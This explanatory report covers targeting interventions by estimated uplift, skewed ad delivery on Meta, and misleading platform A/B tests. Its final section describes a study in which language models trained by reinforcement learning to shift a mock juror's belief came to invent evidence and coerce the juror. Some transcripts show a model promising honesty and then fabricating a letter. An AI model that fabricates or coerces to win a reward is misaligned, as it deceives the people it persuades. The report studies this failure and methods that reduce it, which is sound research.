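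It can draw the curve from the trial it has already run. Among the quarter of participants with the highest scores, the coin flip gave some a letter and others none, and the difference between their vaccination rates is the effect of writing to that quarter. This check must use participants whose data did not train the model. Athey and colleagues divided their students into ten parts, trained the model on nine, ranked the students in the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. One trial can therefore compare many targeting rules without a new campaign for each.

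### Customers at risk of leaving

Companies have traditionally tried to keep customers by using models to find those most likely to leave and sending them an offer. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two field experiments to test whether these were the right customers to target. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Ascarza estimated how each customer's response depended on past behaviour, then compared choosing customers by their risk of leaving with choosing them by their sensitivity to the offer.

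Choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer rather than their risk of leaving lowered the departure rate by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Sending the offer to the customers at highest risk sometimes increased departures. Ascarza concludes that some retention programmes fail because firms send a reasonable offer to the wrong customers.

Grewal (2019) notes in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that the two rules were compared in simulations on the trial data; the companies did not run them side by side. Such a simulation is legitimate because the offer was randomly assigned, so the customers each rule chooses include some who got it and some who did not. But it can't show how a rule would perform a year later on customers who joined after the trial. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* reports two further field experiments that favour ranking customers by the offer's effect on departures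 and later cash flow, after subtracting the offer's cost.

### Students and financial-aid forms

The student trials show how hard it is to guess in advance whom to contact. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the non-profit ideas42 tested text and email reminders on more than 53,000 community college students, who had to renew their federal financial aid applications. The reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37 to 43 per cent in the first year and from 38 to 50 per cent in the second.

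Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the university could have reminded only half of the students.

| How to choose half of the students | Share of the full gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file first | less than a third |
| At random | half |
| Highest uplift first, by causal forest | about 68% (95% confidence interval 60 to 77) |
| Highest uplift first, by a simple model built on the predicted baseline | about 75% (67 to 84) |

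Starting with the students least likely to file was worse than picking names at random. Starting with the most likely did well, but the best rule began with students in the middle and left the least likely until last. Athey and colleagues suggest that a weak nudge works best on people already close to acting. Spiess told Walsh (2024), in *A.I. Can Help “Personalize” Policies to Reach the Right People*, that prioritising the students unlikely to file would have meant "pursuing exactly the wrong people". The intervals for the last two rules in the table overlap, so the simple model's lead over the forest is less secure than the lead both have over the low-baseline rule.

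The simple model assumes that a reminder has the same effect on everyone's log-odds of filing:

logit P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = t) = α(x) + βt.

Here α(x) is the student's starting point, which a flexible machine-learning model can estimate well, and β is the effect of the reminder. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. If a reminder multiplied the odds by 1.5, a student with a 50 per cent chance of filing would rise to 60 per cent, while a student at 10 per cent would rise only to about 14 and one at 90 per cent to about 93. The model therefore always predicts the largest gains for students near 50 per cent. It did well in New York because the actual effects roughly followed that pattern, and because estimating one number, β, requires far less data than estimating a separate effect for every kind of student.

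The charity could not safely copy this approach. The model would rank the wavering group first (baseline 40 per cent) and the distrustful second (30 per cent), because a single positive β cannot represent people whom contact discourages. The mistake would not show if the charity sent 25,000 letters, but with 50,000 it would gain 750 vaccinations instead of 1,750. Athey and colleagues found no evidence that the reminders discouraged any students, so the problem did not arise there.

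Athey and colleagues have narrowed their claim. The October 2023 abstract reported that intermediate students were the best targets, and the May 2024 revision added "in our specific application". *Scaling Nudges* (2025) supports part of the pattern. It analyses 123 randomised trials with over 20 million people, plus two large trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, and finds that nudges tend to work less well on people with a low baseline than on those with a moderately high one. This gives the charity a reason to doubt the plan of writing to the least likely, but a tendency across many trials can't show who on its list would react badly.

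In other fields the useful predictor is different. Knittel and Stolper (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, studied repeated messages that encouraged households to save electricity. The average saving was 9 kilowatt hours a month, but predicted savings ranged from about 1 to 33, and a household's earlier consumption was among the strongest predictors. A rule such as "contact the middle first" describes the effect of one message on one population, and it may fail when either changes. A sponsor that adopts the rule without running its own trial is guessing, much like one that contacts the neediest first.

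A sponsor can sometimes find a good rule without a forest. In New York, students who had dropped out before the reminders responded less to them, and dividing students by enrolment alone separated those with high effects from those with low effects about as well as the forest's estimates did. The charity should test a few obvious divisions like this before paying for anything more elaborate.

### An average of zero in an election campaign

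It can be hard to tell whom even a very large campaign moved. In 2020, Acronym, a left-leaning American non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It targeted voters in five battleground states whom its models rated as persuadable, meaning they had a predicted 30 to 70 per cent chance of supporting Trump, and kept a random holdout group. For *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) checked the public voting records of about 1.7 million people in the targeted group and 288,000 in the holdout. The average person in the targeted group was served the adverts 754 times.

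The adverts changed turnout by an average of −0.06 percentage points (confidence interval −0.30 to 0.17). Among people who leaned towards Biden (scores of 30 to 40), turnout rose by 0.4 points (standard error 0.2). Among those who leaned towards Trump (scores of 60 to 70), it fell by 0.3 points (standard error 0.3). The 0.7-point difference between the two groups was statistically significant (P = 0.036), but the fall among Trump leaners alone could easily be chance.

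Aggarwal and colleagues had planned to compare voters by party registration, but this was missing for 72 per cent of them, so they also split voters by Trump score and disclosed the change. Researchers who can choose among many possible splits will sometimes find a significant result by chance. However, political scientists had predicted the direction of this effect, and an analysis across the whole range of scores gave a similar result. The finding is therefore plausible, but a P value of 0.036 after a change of plan is modest support for it.

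Turnout was also an imperfect measure of what Acronym wanted, which was votes for Biden. The researchers could see whether people voted but not for whom. Some Trump leaners may have stayed at home because they had changed their minds about him, or only because the adverts had dampened their enthusiasm. If a sponsor counted lower turnout on the other side as a success, it would reward its system for discouraging people from voting, which many sponsors would want to rule out.

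*Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* lists five corrections, none of which changes a conclusion. One corrects the audience size to 1,993,216 people, which makes the cost $4.46 per person. At that price, a 0.4-point increase in turnout among Biden leaners works out to about $1,100 per extra voter, ignoring any effect on how people voted.

Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reran the analysis from the original data and code and confirmed the results. They then applied a causal forest, which gave larger and statistically significant effects for almost every group and for average turnout. They attribute the discrepancy to the method and do not think it undermines the original findings. Still, the randomised comparison gives the average effect without any model of who responds, so when a forest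 gives a different average for the same people, the sponsor should find out why before trusting its estimates for smaller groups. One possible cause is that Acronym gave 18 subsets of voters different chances of being assigned to the holdout group, which any analysis has to correct for.

### Financial advice that backfired

*When Algorithmic Nudging Backfires* reports a trial of retirement-savings advice with 4,322 customers. Some received personal advice generated by a machine-learning model, while the others all received the same general advice, based on average past investments. The personal advice improved outcomes for customers with managerial backgrounds but backfired for those with backgrounds in computer science. By the study's estimate, giving it only to the most receptive customers could raise contributions by up to 34 per cent.

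The comparison was with general advice, so customers in computing did worse than they would have with a plainer message, but not necessarily worse than with no message. The 34 per cent figure is the upper end of a projection, which the company has not yet tested by giving the advice only to the chosen customers. Dividing 4,322 people by occupation leaves small groups, so the result for computer scientists needs repeating.

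A larger trial supports this. In *Identifying heterogeneity using recursive partitioning*, Shah, Osborne and colleagues (2023) sent text messages about voluntary retirement saving to people in Mexico, in an experiment with 97,149 participants. A message about securing the family's future raised contributions overall but lowered them significantly in some groups. So even if the charity's letter succeeds on average, it may harm some of the people who get it.

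### How much to trust an uplift score

Uplift estimates are noisy because each is the difference between two uncertain rates. If 200 people with the same characteristics got letters and 200 did not, and the vaccination rates were 46 and 40 per cent, the estimated uplift would be 6 points with a standard error of about 5. To reduce the standard error to 1 point, the charity would need about 4,900 such people in each group. Athey, who calls the method "data hungry" in Walsh's article, had tens of thousands of students, and the forest still exaggerated how much the effect differed between them. Athey and colleagues found that the actual differences were between 55 and 79 per cent as large as predicted.

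The scores at the top of the list will be the most inflated, because they are partly due to luck, like the score of the best letter out of twenty. The charity can correct for this by discounting the scores and by judging the campaign on a fresh holdout group rather than on the model's forecast.

The software is also easy to get wrong. In their *Corrigendum to “Big Loans to Small Businesses”*, Bryan, Karlan and Osman (2025) reported an error in the code for a machine-learning analysis of which entrepreneurs gain from larger loans. The original paper had appeared in a leading economics journal the year before, and the researchers found the error only during follow-up work.

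Targeting helps little when effects are small and similar across people. If a letter raised each person's chance of vaccination by between 1 and 2 percentage points, with an average of 1.5, even perfect targeting of 25,000 letters would produce at most 125 more vaccinations than sending them at random. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders were cheap and apparently harmless, so leaving students out would mainly have spared them some messages. ideas42 expects this kind of analysis to help most when a sponsor has several versions of a programme, plenty of data on past behaviour, and some options that are expensive but work well for certain people.

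Groups also change. People who wavered last winter may have formed a habit, or a news story about side effects may have made some of them distrustful. Athey told Walsh that a model can adapt to a population with a different mix of ages or incomes, but not to one that differs in some systemic way. The charity can detect such changes by sending a small share of its letters at random each year and comparing the recipients with people it randomly left out. Taking 1,000 letters from the wavering group would mean about 50 fewer vaccinations, a small loss for finding out whether last year's ranking still holds.

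Some extra vaccinations may also prevent more illness than others. The 250 in the unlikely group might be among frail people who would otherwise end up in hospital. If each prevented more than six times as much illness as a vaccination in the wavering group, the unlikely group would be the better choice. Haushofer et al. (2022) study this trade-off for cash payments in Kenya, where they test whether the poorest households are also those that gain most. A sponsor can give more weight to the people it most wants to help, as Athey and colleagues suggest, or treat a low uplift among them as a sign that they need something other than a letter.

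A high uplift can be a warning, because it shows that a message changes someone's behaviour but not why. *Who Feels the Nudge?* studies messages that encouraged people to take charge of their retirement investments. Those who responded tended to believe wrongly that they understood finance. They were more likely to use advisers who steered them into high-fee funds, and their savings grew more slowly as a result. People who did understand finance, and people who knew they didn't, mostly ignored the messages and stayed in the cheap default fund. An uplift model trained on those responses would have sent more messages to the people they harmed.

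*Do Savings Nudges Cause Borrowing?* (Medina and Pagel, 2022) reports more mixed results from an experiment with 3.1 million bank customers. The researchers focused on credit card holders with the highest predicted response to a message about saving. These customers saved 6.1 per cent more, by spending less rather than borrowing. But some already had credit card debt and left it unpaid while their low-interest savings grew, which a bank would have missed if it had looked only at savings balances.

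Some targeting methods deliberately select for a psychological trait. In *Treatment Targeting by Scaled Behavioral Measurement*, Bauer, Grunewald and colleagues (2026) tested a message that presented a discount as something the shopper could lose, at an online fashion shop with about 500,000 visitors. They measured how strongly 582 people disliked losses, trained a model to infer this from traces of online behaviour, and used its predictions to decide who should see the message. Revenue rose, and the method did better than causal forests. The stakes are low for a discount on clothes, but the same method could be used to find the people most easily frightened by a letter about flu.

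The charity has said that it will not pressure anxious, bereaved or isolated people, but an uplift model could lead it to do so without anyone deciding to. A chatbot that learns from live users can select the same kinds of people without a list. Deleting sensitive fields from the data gives limited protection, because a model can infer those traits from other behaviour, as the fashion shop's model did. The charity should instead keep those fields from the model but give them to its auditors, who can check whether bereaved or isolated people are more common among the top 25,000 names than on the whole list. If they are, the charity can send those people a plain notice of clinic times or leave them out.

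## Handing delivery to an advertising platform

The charity can choose all 25,000 people who get a posted letter, but if it buys adverts on a social network, it chooses only who is eligible to see them. The platform's system then selects who actually sees them, using predictions that the charity cannot inspect. A sponsor can therefore pick a good measure and a good audience and still reach the wrong people.

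### How an advert auction works

On Facebook and Instagram, which both belong to Meta, delivery works roughly as follows:

1. The charity uploads an advert and sets an audience (say, all adults in Leeds), a budget and an objective. Under a "reach" objective, the platform tries to show the advert to as many people as possible. Under "traffic" it looks for people likely to click, and under "conversions" for people likely to buy or book.
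2. Whenever there is space to show one of those adults an advert, the platform holds an auction among all the adverts aimed at that person.
3. A model predicts how likely the person is to do what each advertiser wants, and the platform also scores the quality of each advert.
4. The advert with the highest total value gets the space.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

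total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

Advertisers generally set only a budget and let the platform bid for them. Meta's machine-learning systems control all three numbers on the right, and advertisers see none of them.

Suppose the charity's bid is £1.50 per click and its quality score is worth £0.01. Three people in its audience open the app:

| Person | Predicted click rate | Charity's total value | Best rival's total value | Winner |
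|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 50 who reads health pages | 4% | £0.07 | £0.05 | Charity |
| Man of 50 who does not | 1% | £0.025 | £0.04 | Rival |
| Woman of 28 whom many shops want to reach | 4% | £0.07 | £0.09 | Rival |

The charity wanted to reach all three people but reached only one. It missed the man because the platform predicted that he would not click, and the younger woman because other advertisers valued her more. Over thousands of auctions, these two effects can skew the audience even when the advertiser's audience setting is neutral.

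Step 3 predicts propensity, not uplift. Even if the charity uploads a list of only wavering people, a traffic objective will steer the charity's budget towards the people most likely to click, whether or not the advert changes what they do.

### Skewed audiences from neutral settings

In *Algorithmic bias*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a field test of an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. They meant it to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. They attribute the gap to price. Many advertisers compete for younger women, particularly those aged 25 to 34 according to the Lazaridis Institute, so a system that seeks the cheapest views will show the advert to more men. Women who saw the advert clicked more often than men did, so lack of interest does not explain the gap.

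Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation in *Discrimination through optimization* by running the same advert on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55 per cent of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45 per cent at the highest. A small pilot may therefore reach a different mix of people from the large campaign that follows it.

To isolate the effect of an advert's content, the team then advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, to the same audience and with the same budget, so that every advert faced the same competition. They made five versions of each advert, four showing people of different race and sex and one showing nobody. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the team built the audience from North Carolina voter records, taking white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. They then inferred race from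 the region of each view.

The audience for the lumber job adverts was over 90 per cent male and over 70 per cent white. The audience for the janitor job adverts was over 65 per cent female and over 75 per cent Black. Across the housing adverts, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51 to 72 per cent.

Another experiment suggests that these skews began before the first viewers clicked on the ads. The team made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98 per cent transparent, so people saw only a white square, though the image file still contained the picture. Among all US users, the audience was 58 per cent male for the "masculine" squares and 44 per cent male for the "feminine" ones. Viewers could not have caused that difference, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images in advance. An advertiser can therefore change an ad's audience by changing only the photograph.

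### The price of reaching people who disagree

Much of the same team later studied political adverts in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019). They ran adverts for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump alongside a neutral one encouraging people to vote. When they aimed all three at the same registered voters, Democrats made up almost 70 per cent of the audience for the Sanders advert, 47 per cent for the neutral one and under 40 per cent for the Trump one.

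They also aimed each advert at people whom Facebook had classified as conservative. On the first day they got these results:

| Advert | Conservatives reached | Cost per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 7,588 | $10.98 |
| Neutral | 6,584 | $12.65 |
| Sanders | 4,772 | $15.39 |

The Sanders advert cost 40 per cent more per view than the Trump advert when shown to conservatives, while the Trump advert cost more when shown to liberals. Costs also rose as the campaign ran out of the people who were cheapest to reach. Reaching the first thousand conservatives with the Sanders advert cost about $10, but once it had reached 10,000, the next thousand cost about $37.

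As with the transparent pictures, the researchers checked whether viewers' reactions were responsible. They made adverts that looked identical to users but linked to a page on their own server. The server showed Facebook's software a copy of a candidate's website but sent people who clicked to a voter registration page. In one conservative audience, the advert that Facebook's software associated with Sanders still cost 1.5 times as much per person reached as the one it associated with Trump.

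The team spent about $13,700 on its own adverts, so the exact prices are a poor guide to what a large campaign would pay. The skew depended on what Facebook could infer about people. When the researchers targeted known political donors, they found no significant difference between the three audiences.

A more recent study covers far more adverts, but with a weaker design. In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) analysed over 110,000 adverts from parties and candidates in 25 countries before the 2024 European elections. None of the adverts in their main analysis were targeted by gender. After allowing for differences in content, timing, competition and age targeting, they found that the share of men minus the share of women in the audience was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties' adverts than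 for other parties' adverts. The share of men itself was therefore only about 3 points higher, for example 57 per cent instead of 54.

Germany had the largest imbalance towards men. Bär and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that adverts from the populist AfD reached considerably more men than other parties' adverts did in the 2021 German election. But the researchers did not run the adverts themselves, so they cannot rule out unmeasured differences between populist parties and the others. They say only that the pattern may reflect bias in delivery. The controlled experiments with Sanders and Trump adverts are better evidence that delivery causes such skews, although they are older and much smaller.

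A skew can sometimes help the sponsor. Letters put off the distrustful people on the charity's list, so a platform that avoided them would help the charity. But the charity would not know this, and the same system would also favour the habitual group.

### What Meta changed

In the first reforms, made to settle lawsuits in 2019, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or postcode. This did not address the skews that Ali and colleagues found, which arose even when advertisers chose neutral targeting settings.

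A 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice dealt with delivery itself. It required Meta to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System for housing adverts. The system compares the mix of people who see an advert with the mix who could have seen it, weighted by how many adverts of any kind each person sees. If E is a group's share of the eligible views and D its share of the actual ones, the variance is

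½ × Σ |E − D|,

where Σ means adding up over the groups. If men and women should each get half of the views but get 40 and 60 per cent, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 per cent. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two mixes closer together. For housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, Meta has to keep the variance by gender to 10 per cent or less in 91.7 per cent of cases, and the variance by estimated race in 81 per cent.

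Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside using adverts for things like golf and hair products. They ran each advert twice, once labelled as housing, which turns the system on, and once without the label. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. These results probably overstate the system's effect, because the researchers had to estimate the eligible mix from the adjusted adverts. Their cost figures do not depend on that estimate. With the system on, adverts reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 per cent more.

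Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where it seemed to have less effect. Without the system, the hair advert's audience was 60 to 65 per cent Black. Labelling it as a housing advert reduced this to 43 or 44 per cent, but labelling it as a job or credit advert reduced it only to between 55 and 60 per cent. This comparison used a single advert and three audiences, so results might differ for other adverts.

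The settlement also measures balance by views rather than by people reached. According to the audit, an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

A vaccination advert does not fall under housing, jobs or credit, so the charity would have to correct any skew itself. The simplest method is to split the budget. Imana and colleagues replaced one $20 campaign with four $5 campaigns, each aimed at one combination of race and sex. In most cases, the four campaigns reached more people in every group than the single campaign did with Meta's system on. *Social media as a recruitment platform for a nationwide online survey* describes a similar fix for a COVID-19 survey that had attracted too many women. The researchers added an advert that only men could see, and the number and share of men who responded went up. Splitting the budget lets the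 sponsor set how much it spends on each group, but the platform still picks the individuals within each group.

### When an A/B test compares audiences

Suppose the charity uses the platform's A/B test to compare two adverts. The platform randomly decides which people are eligible for advert A and which for advert B, but the auction still determines who in each group sees the advert. If the delivery system shows A and B to different kinds of people, the test compares audiences as well as adverts. Marketing researchers Braun and Schwartz call this **divergent delivery**.

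It can make the worse advert win. In the following example, B does better than A with both kinds of people, but the platform shows A mostly to responsive users:

| | Advert A | Advert B |
|---|---|---|
| Response among responsive users | 6% | 7% |
| Response among other users | 1% | 2% |
| Responsive users' share of the audience | 80% | 30% |
| Overall response | 5.0% | 3.5% |

The overall figures are weighted averages:

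A: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.0

B: 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.5

If both adverts had gone to an audience that was half responsive, A would have scored 3.5 per cent and B 4.5. B would win by one point whenever both audiences had the same mix of users. But the share of responsive users is 50 percentage points higher in A's audience than in B's, and these users respond 5 points more often than others, which raises A's score by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points relative to B's. Subtracting B's one-point advantage leaves the 1.5-point lead that the charity sees. With these response rates, A comes out ahead whenever its share of responsive users is more than 20 points higher than B's.

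If the charity concluded that A was the better text and used it in letters to 25,000 people, it would lose about 250 responses, assuming that people respond to letters as they do to adverts.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measured how common the problem is. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, which gave them access to data that outsiders cannot see. They compared audiences on 86 characteristics, including age, gender and 72 numbers that summarise a user's behaviour when ranking adverts. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22 per cent of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers' threshold for a notable difference.

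Giving both adverts the same objective, audience, budget and bidding did not solve the problem by itself. Much depended on which objective the advertiser chose:

| Objective, with matched settings | Differences above 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Awareness (includes reach) | 5% |
| Conversions | 14% |
| Leads | 23% |
| Engagement | 28% |
| Traffic | 29% |

The charity would probably choose traffic if it were counting clicks, and that is where the audiences differed most.

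Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful, because it lets advertisers see how each advert would perform in normal use. This is fair if the charity only wants to know which advert will get more clicks on the same platform with the same settings. But the test does not show which advert has better text, or whether either leads to vaccinations that would not have happened anyway.

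### Test designs and delivery reports

To find out whether an advert has any effect, the charity can use Meta's Lift test, which randomly assigns some people to a holdout group. They go through the same auction as everyone else, but if the charity's advert wins, the platform removes it at the last moment and shows the next best one. The delivery system therefore treats both groups alike. In 3,204 Lift tests, only 0.16 per cent of the differences between the groups exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. But a Lift test measures the effect only on the people the platform selected for that advert. If the charity ran separate tests for A and B, each result would be valid for a different audience, so comparing them would not show which text was better.

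Comparing texts on the platform requires a more restrictive set-up. Burtch and colleagues recommend a reach objective and the same audience, budget, bidding and schedule for both adverts, so that only the adverts differ. The advertiser should also choose by hand where the adverts appear, because automatic placement might put one mainly on Facebook and the other mainly on Instagram. In their strictest analysis, which also limited how often each person saw an advert, they found no sign of imbalance. However, only three of the 181,890 tests met the conditions, and the researchers had to search two years of records to find 17 more. They also ran their own test, with five adverts and over 1.8 million views, and again found no imbalance. Other researchers have begun to follow this guidance. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on how the comments under a post affect behaviour,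 optimised for reach rather than engagement.

Choosing a reach objective does not always prevent skew, since the price gap between the Sanders and Trump adverts appeared with that objective. Two adverts that differ only in their headline may reach similar audiences, but skew is probably more likely if one shows a nurse and the other a rugby player.

The easiest way to compare texts is to avoid the platform's auction. The charity can split its email list at random and send each half a different version, so it knows who was sent which.

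If the charity does test on the platform, it can check the delivery report for signs of divergence. Meta's reports break down each advert's audience by age and gender, but not by the other characteristics in the study. For gender and for each age group, the charity can divide the difference between the two audiences by its standard error to get a t-statistic. Burtch and colleagues found that when any of these t-statistics exceeded 1.5, the audiences also tended to differ in ways that advertisers cannot see. If each advert reached 10,000 people, and women made up 52 per cent of one audience and 50 per cent of the other, the t-statistic would be about 2.8, well above 1.5.

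This check is strict, because with six age groups and gender, more than half of perfectly balanced tests would exceed 1.5 somewhere by chance. Passing it does not guarantee that the audiences match in other ways. The charity should also look at cost per person and views per person in each group, because the overall cost can be low even if the platform has stopped reaching older men. Running a neutral advert at the same time, as the political study did, helps to show whether a skew comes from the charity's advert or from who was online that week.

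## Training a model to change beliefs

The charity could also discuss the flu vaccine through a chatbot on its own website, where no auction decides who sees what. A developer could train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, using the change in each user's belief as the reward. This reward does not depend on whether the chatbot's claims are true, so if an invented statistic changes users' beliefs as much as a real one, training reinforces the use of both equally.

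Few sponsors could arrange thousands of conversations with real people for each round of training, so researchers often use language models to simulate the audience. But a claim that persuades a language model may not persuade a person. In two simulation studies, false claims mostly increased as models became more persuasive. Much larger experiments with people also found that accuracy fell, but they found little evidence that the false claims were what persuaded people.

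### A courtroom with a fixed list of evidence

In an open debate it is hard to tell whether a model has invented a claim, because it can draw on anything in its training data. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by using records of Old Bailey trials from 1674 to 1913. Each of their 1,221 cases has a list of evidence, and the prosecutor may use only what is on it, so any witness, document or figure in a speech that is not on the list is a fabrication. They trained their models on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing.

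The prosecutor gives three speeches of about 500 words each. After each speech, the juror replies with its reasons and a probability of guilt, and the prosecutor reads the reply before speaking again. One version of the juror starts at a probability of 0.5. The other, which Wei and colleagues call stubborn, starts at 0.1 and has instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

The prosecutor's instructions are to make conviction as likely as possible, but they include the sentence "Be honest about what you present." The juror is told that the prosecutor may leave evidence out, but that any evidence it reveals is true.

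The reward for a game is

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f,

where μ₃ − μ₀ is the belief shift over the three speeches and r_f is a score for using the correct format. The training method compares several attempts at the same case and shifts the model towards the ones that scored best. Wei and colleagues made 100 such adjustments, or steps.

An automated judge then checked each game for 42 persuasion strategies. The researchers class 31 of these as aligned and 11 as misaligned. Four of the misaligned strategies distort the facts, including false information (here, fabricated evidence) and misrepresentation (twisting an item on the list). The other seven are coercive. They include making threats, posing as an official, misstating the burden of proof and "belief coercion", in which the prosecutor tells the juror what probability or verdict to reach.

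The charity might sort these strategies differently. The aligned group includes time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and small cues that often work without the listener noticing. Some uses of these would count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. On the other hand, the researchers' example of coercive language, "I urge you to update your belief", is mild for a prosecutor. The count of fabricated claims is easier to interpret than the count of misaligned strategies because it depends less on how one classifies strategies.

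### What a hundred steps of training changed

The main experiments trained two small models from the Qwen family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Against the stubborn juror, the results were:

| | Before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief shift, Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Average belief shift, Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per game | about 1 | more than 6 |

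The stubborn juror starts at 0.1, so the largest possible shift is 0.9. An average shift of 0.86 means the juror ended close to certainty in nearly every trial, however strong the evidence was.

The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25 per cent. Fabrications rose much more, partly because a strategy counts only once per game, however often the prosecutor uses it. Nearly every game contained at least one fabrication after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73 per cent after training against the neutral juror. If the same held for the charity's chatbot, training it on sceptics would produce more false claims than training it on undecided people.

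In one published transcript, two men are accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4B prosecutor relied mostly on the listed evidence in its first speech, and the juror's probability of guilt rose to 0.45. The juror said it had seen no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In its second speech, the prosecutor responded with a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was on the evidence list, and no trial in the collection is later than 1913.

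In a forgery case, the juror had already reached 0.92 before the final speech, but the 8B prosecutor still invented a document examiner, bank transfers and a recorded confession. The reward created an incentive to continue because there were still 0.08 points to gain.

The habit of fabricating carried over to settings outside the training. Wei and colleagues tested the models trained as prosecutors in two other roles, a seller inviting a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. Both models fabricated more in these roles than they had before training, and the 8B model's fabrications more than doubled. A larger 14B model showed a similar pattern in the courtroom. A sponsor that trains a chatbot on one topic therefore needs to check it on other topics before reusing it for them.

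### Which tactics went with conviction

To see which strategies the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games played by the 4B and 8B models, checking whether the juror ended up more convinced when a given strategy appeared. The prompts varied, and some told the prosecutor to use a single named strategy.

If prosecutors fabricate more in weak cases, where there is little real evidence, a simple comparison could make fabrication seem to work badly even if it helps. The researchers therefore removed the average effect of each case, and of each combination of prompt and model, from the juror's final probability. For example, if the juror averages 0.7 in a certain case, and games with a certain prompt and model end 0.05 higher than usual, then a game that ends at 0.9 counts as 0.15 above expectation. They made the same adjustment to the record of whether each strategy appeared,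 then correlated the adjusted records with the adjusted probabilities.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly correlated with larger shifts in belief, and they were also the ones that training had increased most. But some aligned strategies, including logical appeal, also correlated with larger shifts. Wei and colleagues conclude that the reward does not distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of convincing the juror, so training can settle on whichever are easiest to find.

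This explanation is plausible, but the correlations do not prove that fabrication caused the larger shifts. A game with more invented evidence may also contain more claims of every kind, and the adjustment does not account for that. Belief coercion may work differently on a language model than on a person. A model juror that has to output a number may simply copy one the prosecutor suggests.

### Deception or failure to notice

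Wei and colleagues call it deception when a prosecutor presents false evidence that it can tell is false, and hallucination when it fails to recognise that the claim has no support. To separate the two, they collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training, and asked the models at each of these stages whether the claims were true. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, it was placed mid-trial as the prosecutor, and the judge interrupted to ask for a truthful answer.

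Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but the models became worse at recognising any given set of fabrications as training went on. They also made more mistakes in the role of prosecutor than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications come from both deception and hallucination.

The answers given in role are ambiguous because a prosecutor that falsely tells the judge a claim is true may be continuing the deception. The answers to direct questions are better evidence that the model fails to recognise fabrications. Either way, the charity could not rely on asking its chatbot whether it had made anything up, especially during a conversation.

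### What reduced the misaligned strategies

Wei and colleagues first tried guidance, giving the prosecutor definitions of all 42 strategies and telling it which 11 it must never use. Before any reinforcement learning, this cut the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2 per cent for the 4B model and 13.8 per cent for the 8B model. They also tried first training the model to copy demonstrations, which were 614 games without any misaligned strategies. When the demonstrations came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, guidance and demonstrations together cut the number by 45.1 per cent for the 4B model and 16.4 per cent for the 8B model.

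Most of this improvement wore off once the models trained on belief shift alone, though those that had copied GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. The written rules did not change what the models were rewarded for. In one transcript, the 4B prosecutor lists the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and writes that it will make no false claims, then presents an invented letter, supposedly written by the victim's secretary before an assault.

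The researchers then changed the reward itself, subtracting 0.3 for each type of misaligned strategy that the judge found in a game. After 200 steps, with guidance in the prompt, the results were:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned strategies, penalties only | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Misaligned strategies, penalties and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −72.1% | −60.5% |
| Belief shift, penalties only | +27.3% | +26.0% |
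| Belief shift, penalties and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The penalties made the models less persuasive. Without them, and with the basic prompt, training raised the belief shift by about 76 per cent for the 4B model and 132 per cent for the 8B model. Adding the demonstrations gave the best results on both measures, and Wei and colleagues describe these results as comparable to those of GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.5. Demonstrations generated by the small models themselves made little difference once training with penalties was under way.

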